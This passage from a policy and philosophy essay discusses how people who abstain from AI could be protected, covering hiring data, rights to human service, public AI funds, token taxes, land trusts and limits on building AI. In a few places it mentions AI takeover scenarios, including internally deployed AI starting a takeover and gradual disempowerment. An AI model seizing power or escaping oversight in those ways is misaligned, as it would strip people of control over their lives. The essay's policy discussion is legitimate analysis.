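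Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and offers AI only as a possible cause. The pre-pandemic trend is also an unreliable estimate of how many white-collar workers firms would have wanted in 2026.

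If AI is responsible, the pattern is partly the reverse of what happened when telephone operators lost their jobs, because older operators suffered most. Young women also lost a common first job then, but they found others. Today's graduates may do the same, and the 2026 figures don't rule that out. It would be more worrying if AI removed entry-level jobs in many careers at once, because young people did much of the adapting in both the operators' cities and the towns exposed to Chinese imports.

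### Whether organisations will slow AI down

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. A hospital that buys a better model, for example, still has to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The researchers accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones.

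New technologies have often spread slowly at first. American factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around steam engines. Edmund Cartwright began work on his power loom in 1784, and 36 years later machines still wove only 10% of British cotton cloth. But their share rose to 95% in the next 25 years, so a slow start is a poor guide to how fast a change will be later.

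Existing organisations also delay change less if new ones can replace them. Handloom weavers could lose their work even if the merchants who employed them did not reorganise, because somebody else could build a mill. A firm that starts with AI agents and hardly any staff has no old procedures to change. It would still need customers, permits and insurance, which is a reason to expect some delay, particularly in medicine or law. Delay is less likely where people can adopt a tool on their own, as the Skolt herders did.

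If Kapoor and colleagues are right, people who abstain from AI mainly gain time to prepare. A community with 40 years' warning could buy land, train teachers and press for legal protection. Open-ended work will still need people as long as the chasm they describe lasts, because AGI will not have arrived. If the chasm closes, organisations' slowness to adopt AI would delay the loss of that work but not prevent it.

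### What helped people adapt

Time helped, mostly because each generation could enter different work from the last. A change that takes 40 years lets many people finish their careers and their children train for something else, while one that takes five reaches nearly everyone mid-career. Kapoor and colleagues point out that AGI would not necessarily shorten the change. But even when adaptation across generations works, it is awkward for people who abstain from AI. The young women who became typists did well because they did not need to be telephone operators. If abstainers' children adapted in the same way, they would leave their parents' way of life.

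Control over whether to adopt a technology helped when people exercised it together. The Skolt herders each decided for themselves whether to buy a snowmobile, and ended up with a division of wealth that probably few of them wanted. Amish districts vote on their rules, so they have a better chance of noticing and limiting such effects. With AGI, a community could still make such rules, but they would not bind its competitors. The mills would have ruined the handloom weavers even if every weaver had refused to use a power loom.

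Outside support made some losses easier to bear. Telephone companies asked local businesses to hire their former operators, and Finland paid benefits to people in Sevettijärvi. An economy with AGI could afford far more support, if its government still had a reason to provide it. But the local businesses had jobs to offer, and Finland could tax people who worked. Each change had affected one trade and barely touched the rest of the economy. If AI replaced workers everywhere, no unaffected region or industry would be left to take them in. Edward River also shows that people who rely entirely on support can lose control to those who provide it.

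AGI would do the most damage to the fourth source of help, new work that needed people. The power loom and the dial telephone each did only one kind of work, so weavers and telephone operators who lost their jobs could do something else, such as keeping a shop's accounts or serving lunch. In the model Allen uses, cheap labour encourages firms to invent new tasks for people. But AI that can do every kind of task could do the new ones too, and employers would compare its cost with a person's wage from the first day. The nearest precedent is the horse, which was replaced once engines could do nearly all its work.

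Societies have a long record of recovering after machines displaced workers, but those machines always left whole kinds of work to people. The record is therefore weak evidence that people would recover from AGI, and much stronger evidence that they would recover from AI that stopped short of AGI and still left whole kinds of work to them. With AGI, people would have to look for jobs that customers or the law reserved for humans. Some such jobs would probably exist, but displaced weavers and operators never had to depend on them.

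## What could keep the choice open

If AGI left too few jobs for the workers it displaced, people who wanted to live without AI would need some other protection. Most proposals would give them legal rights, an income or land. A more drastic proposal would stop companies from building the most capable AI.

### A right to deal with a person

California has created a limited right to reach a human being. From 1 January 2027, when a customer asks for a person, a business must try to connect them to one within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) says of chatbots that "everybody hates them", but also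 notes that companies save money by using them instead of hiring people. CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, opposed the bill, arguing that it would be costly and affect service quality.

This law does not cover public offices, smaller firms, services with a free version, or hospitals, even when a patient is asking about a bill. Only public prosecutors can sue under it, not customers, and the penalty is at most $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law also doesn't require the person who answers to have the power to change anything, so a company could let AI refuse a refund and hire someone to explain the refusal.

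European law comes closer to guaranteeing a human decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. But *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that Article 22 does not apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, as long as the employee does not simply approve whatever the system recommends. Article 22 therefore gives people who avoid AI no right to keep it out of the decision.

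Governments can also weaken such a right. The GDPR now prohibits automated decisions, with limited exceptions, but the European Commission proposed to permit them under certain conditions. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from the digital-rights network EDRi, warned that automation could become the default in hiring and credit. Member states removed the change from an early compromise draft, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. They agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. *AI* (2026), from the privacy campaign group noyb, says the agreed text would let companies use personal data for AI without consent. If so, even a family that never used a computer could end up in training data through a neighbour's messages.

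Some rights to human help apply only to one industry. An EU directive lets people who buy financial products online ask for human intervention when the seller uses a chatbot or automated advice, according to a European Parliament summary. Ireland put this into law in 2026, as Mason Hayes & Curran's *new rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026) explains. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) found that EU consumers had no general right of this kind covering all industries.

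In medicine, the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm distinguish a weak right, to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning done entirely by AI, from a strong right, to refuse any involvement of AI. As *Data over dialogue* (2025) explains, they think that patients' autonomy and the risk of discrimination justify only the weak right. They defend the strong right on the ground that patients can reasonably worry about what AI will do to health care as a whole. Abstainers would want the strong right, which would cost much more to provide. A hospital that read every scan with AI would have to keep some doctors skilled at reading scans without it, for very few patients.

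People may also suffer for using their rights. California lets employees opt out of some decisions made by AI, but *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) warns that those who do may look resistant to technology and risk their jobs or promotions. Many employees therefore never opt out.

### Income and ownership

None of these rights would give people the money to live without AI, for example by buying a farm. In June 2026 US senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies. A one-time 50% tax on their stock would place that stock in a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). McNeal (2026) reports in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and pay everyone about $1,000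 from an initial 5% dividend. The plan also includes money for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

A family of four would receive $4,000, which would not cover the $6,000 property tax on the 100-acre farm in the earlier example. To pay everyone $20,000 at the same rate, the fund would have to be worth about $140 trillion. A fund that large is more plausible if AI replaces most workers, because AI companies would then be worth far more. The fund would therefore grow as people came to need it.

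The idea is popular. In a survey described by Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, that share supported making AI companies hand over half their stock. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of government stakes in companies overlook their civic benefits. Sanders's bill would, for example, create an independent commission that could block decisions harmful to the public. But a government that owns half of an AI company also loses money when it restricts that company. AI companies may even welcome public investment as insurance against regulation, suggests Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

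Alaska's experience shows that governments can cut such payments. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but its constitution protects only the fund's capital, not the dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, to roughly $1,000, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Such cuts would be harder to make if households owned their investments directly, as Tom Davidson suggests.

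A token tax would raise money from the use of AI instead of its ownership. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model processes, and AI companies often charge by the token. The tax could be, for example, 10% of the price of the tokens a customer buys. Irwin and colleagues propose collecting it where the customer is, so that countries without AI companies also receive revenue.

The companies that rent out computing power would check how many tokens an AI company had sold. If they could not verify the number, they would charge the tax on the average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do the first two steps reliably. A firm could also avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers. Countries with powerful AI industries could threaten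 retaliation, as the United States did when European countries taxed digital services. Irwin and colleagues think countries acting together could resist such threats better than one alone.

A bigger drawback for abstainers is that the tax would apply only to final consumers. A person who pays for a chatbot would be taxed, but an automated farm that buys AI to run its machines would not, so the tax would not help a family that sells lambs compete with that farm. It would also raise little at first. If households spent 5% of national income on AI services, a 10% tax would bring in 0.5% of national income. Irwin and colleagues designed the tax for an economy in which people remain the main consumers, and set aside the more extreme case in which AGI replaces human labour entirely and consumes resources itself.

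Community ownership could protect land more directly than cash could. A community land trust owns the land and leases it to families, who cannot sell it to a developer. This also solves part of the inheritance problem, because a child who takes over the farm does not have to buy out their siblings. In England, the National Trust can declare land inalienable. The trust then cannot sell the land, and a public body can take it against the trust's wishes only through a special procedure in Parliament.

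But a trust can lose its land to creditors, and a government can change the rules. New Communities, a land trust that Black civil-rights activists founded in Georgia in 1969, lost more than 5,000 acres in 1985, after droughts and a federal agency's discriminatory lending had left it in debt. Mexico long barred its ejidos, villages that hold farmland in common, from selling that land, but a constitutional reform in 1992 let their members vote to turn plots into private property.

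### Places without AI

Trusts protect separate pieces of land, but abstainers might want a whole region where they could also keep their own schools, shops and courts. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark imagines a future Earth with some zones for machines, some for machines and people together, and some for people only. The human-only zones ban machines with human-level general intelligence and people who have enhanced themselves with technology. Everyone lives in peace because they respect one another's property.

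A zone large enough to support its own economy could meet all four conditions. A small one would depend on trade, as Mackinac Island in Michigan does. The island has banned cars since 1898, but it lives largely off tourists from the mainland, where people drive. A ban on AI would also be harder to enforce than a ban on cars, because people could use AI without their neighbors noticing. Many households near the Green Bank radio telescope in West Virginia use Wi-Fi despite rules restricting radio interference, even though inspectors can detect the signal. To keep AI out, a zone might have to search people's homes and devices.

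The most ambitious proposal comes from an online essay, *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, where "fooming" means AI improving itself extremely fast. The essay proposes that anyone who starts this process set aside a galaxy where people can live on a planet as much like Earth before AGI as possible. Nobody outside could influence it, even if its inhabitants set up a fascist government or were about to destroy themselves. The request is modest if, as the essay estimates, there are about ten reachable galaxies for every person alive.

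An AI system would have to enforce the ban on AGI, and it would probably have to stay more capable than the inhabitants forever. They would live without AI day to day but depend on it completely for their safety. The author thinks this almost certainly won't happen, and proposes it mainly to make AI developers consider how hard it would be for an AI to keep such a promise for trillions of years. One variation would ban AI for only 100 or 1,000 years, which would at least let later generations reconsider.

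One reader objected that humanity would lose its unity if it split into many galaxies according to how much AI people wanted. The reader preferred to shield people from AI without separating them from everyone else. Most people who abstain from AI have relatives who use it, so they might well agree.

### Limits on building AI

People who live without AI would need less protection if nobody built AI that could replace or overpower people. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they want an international authority to monitor anyone with more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024.

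Such limits are enforceable mainly because training the most capable AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few factories can make. The limits would become harder to enforce as researchers learned to train equally capable AI with fewer chips. If the number of chips needed fell by half every year, a system that takes 100,000 today would take about 100 in ten years. Inspectors would then have to search every country for equipment that could fit in a small office.

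The United States has no such limit. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

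Approval before release would not prevent every kind of takeover, because AI that a company uses only internally could start one, as happens in *AI 2027*. The SAFE AI Act would deal with this better by placing government evaluators inside the companies.

A ban on AGI would also leave existing AI in place, so tax offices could still close their counters and employers could still require staff to use AI. The ban would slow gradual disempowerment because many people would still be needed, but it would not make AI easy to refuse.

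### Who would keep the promises

| Proposal | Conditions it could secure | Who must enforce it | After gradual disempowerment | After a sudden takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to deal with a person | Legal toleration | Prosecutors, regulators and courts | Could survive as a formality | Worthless |
| Public fund or token tax | Income | Tax officials, legislators and fund managers | Pays as long as politicians want it to | Worthless |
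| Community land | Land, and some help with succession | Trustees and courts | Lasts as long as property law protects everyone | Worthless, unless AI has no use for the land |
| Region without AI | All four, if it is large enough | Border guards and inspectors, or an AI system | Depends on more powerful neighbours | Lasts only if the AI in charge upholds it |
| Limits on building AI | All four, indirectly | Governments and international inspectors | Hard to restore once governments depend on AI | Too late, though they might have prevented it |

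Every proposal relies on the institutions in the third column remaining accountable to people. A public fund, for example, makes households less dependent on employers but more dependent on whoever controls the fund. Limits on AI could even concentrate power, because a government that monitored every large computer might keep the best AI for itself.

Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should pass a token tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The same reasoning applies to the other proposals, but an early promise is useful only if it lasts. Suppose a guarantee costs a government 3 units of money a year, and the public can cost it 10 a year by striking and refusing to pay taxes, so the government agrees to the guarantee. If AI later reduces that threatened loss to 1, the government saves 2 a year by breaking its promise, unless breaking it costs at least 2 a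 year in some other way.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nineteenth-century elites who feared revolution faced a similar problem. They could not calm people by promising to share their wealth, because everyone knew they might break the promise once the danger had passed, so they had to share power by extending the vote. By this reasoning, people should use their bargaining power now to secure future bargaining power as well as payments. A law that reserved some posts in the army, courts and tax offices for people would do this, because a government would still need their cooperation. However, it would be expensive, and rival states might not do the same.

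Another way to make a promise last is to give powerful people a reason to keep it. Data centre owners would have a reason to defend a property law that covered both farms and data centres, but not an exemption written only for people who abstain from AI.

Legislators who act early may protect the wrong things or delay useful ones, because nobody knows exactly what AI will be able to do. But voters can have a guarantee repealed if it turns out to be unnecessary while they still have influence, and they may be unable to obtain one if they wait until that influence is gone.

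### If everyone leaves by choice

Even a well-protected way of life could disappear if people stopped wanting it. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka gives one reason to think this would matter. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he argues that people need a culture to choose freely, because it provides their options and gives those options meaning. For example, a girl can aspire to be the village fiddler only if she lives among people who know what a fiddler is and value having one.

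Kymlicka imagines two groups, one large and one small, who are shipwrecked on an island and divide its resources by auction. Everyone gets a fair share, but members of the small group end up scattered among people with a different culture. They have to spend part of their shares to live near one another, while the large group doesn't have to spend anything to keep its culture. He thinks minorities can fairly claim protection against this disadvantage. People who abstain from AI would be in much the same position if AI companies outbid them for land.

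But Kymlicka also distinguishes a culture's existence from its character at any given time. In the 1960s, French-speaking Quebecers largely abandoned a way of life centred on the Catholic Church, yet they remained a distinct people with their own language and institutions. He would protect a minority from outsiders' decisions, but not stop its members from changing their own customs. His theory would therefore do more to protect the Skolt Sámi, who could adopt AI and still be Skolt, than a scattered group whose members have little in common except that they refuse AI.

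Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, replied in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) that people need meaningful options, but these don't all have to come from one culture. Many people take their food, music, religion and ideas from different places and live good lives. Cultures have always mixed, changed and died out, and he thought that people who try to preserve one often preserve an artificial version of it. If he is right, a farmer's daughter who plays the fiddle, consults an AI doctor and works in a city has not lost anything she was owed.

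Waldron's reply is persuasive against the claim that any particular culture must survive. It is weaker if AI makes all cultures more alike, because his cosmopolitan needs a variety of living cultures to borrow from. It also assumes that people who leave have somewhere better to go and are not leaving because they can no longer afford to stay.

Even when most people give up a service freely, the last users may be forced to. In the earlier example, 8,001 people chose to stop using the tax office's counter, and the other 1,999 lost it. Those who switched did not wrong the rest, since nobody has a duty to keep queuing for a neighbour's sake. But the town might still owe the 1,999 some help, as it might owe help to workers whose customers have all gone elsewhere.

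If even the last family living without AI gave up that life gladly, knowing what it was losing and without AI manipulating it, it would be hard to say who had been wronged. But later generations would lose an option that some of them might have wanted. That hardly justifies making anyone's children stay, but it is a good reason to preserve seeds, tools and recordings, and to pay a few people to keep practising the skills.

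In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights in trust, which they can't use until they grow up but which adults can violate before then. A parent who never lets a child learn to read, for instance, closes off most careers before the child can choose one. Feinberg thought education should leave young people with as many opportunities as possible, so he was uneasy about Amish parents ending their children's schooling at 14.

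Under this principle, abstainers should probably teach their children enough about AI to live outside the community, and parents who use AI should make sure their children can also write, argue and make friends without it. The AGI-free galaxy would do badly by this standard, because the children born there could neither see what their ancestors had given up nor leave.

But nobody can keep every option open. The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that parents inevitably rule out some options when they provide others, since a child has only so many hours. Time spent learning the fiddle and the local dialect can't be spent on other things. It is more reasonable to ask that children have several good lives open to them, including at least one outside their parents' community.

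Enhancement makes it harder to keep the choice open. Parents can leave the decision to the child if a treatment works just as well at 18, but they have to decide themselves if it works only in infancy or before birth, and a refusal may then be as permanent as the treatment. Abstaining parents would have a weak case for refusing a treatment that prevented a serious disease, but a stronger one for refusing a treatment that merely helped a child outdo others, particularly if the advantage disappeared once everyone had it.

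### What abstainers may ask of others

Abstainers' strongest claim is to be left alone, because other people lose little by respecting it. Asking others to pay for human clerks or keep land off the market is harder to justify, but societies already pay for many things that only a minority uses. Stopping other people from using AI is much harder to justify.

If medical AI prevented one death a year for every 10,000 people, a country of 10 million that banned it would have 1,000 more deaths a year. Patients who needed it would have a far more serious complaint than people who avoid AI and dislike living in a society that relies on it. Many medical uses, such as reading scans, do not need AGI, so a country could ban the most dangerous systems and keep these. The two groups would still be in conflict if only AGI could find certain cures.

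Abstainers could still support a ban for reasons that AI users share. Suppose that delaying AGI for ten years would cause 10,000 more deaths in that country. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.1 percentage points. People disagree about whether it would, but the argument does not depend on anybody's preference for an organic life. But it justifies a delay only for as long as safety requires, whereas some abstainers would want a permanent ban.

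Public institutions are different because people have to share them. If one party to a lawsuit wants a human judge and the other wants an AI judge, the court can't satisfy both. Voters may reasonably choose human judges for everyone, just as they choose other court procedures, as long as they can later change their minds. A town of people who avoid AI could vote to have only human teachers and officials. But it would have no good reason to stop a sick resident from going to a hospital that uses AI, or from coming home afterwards.
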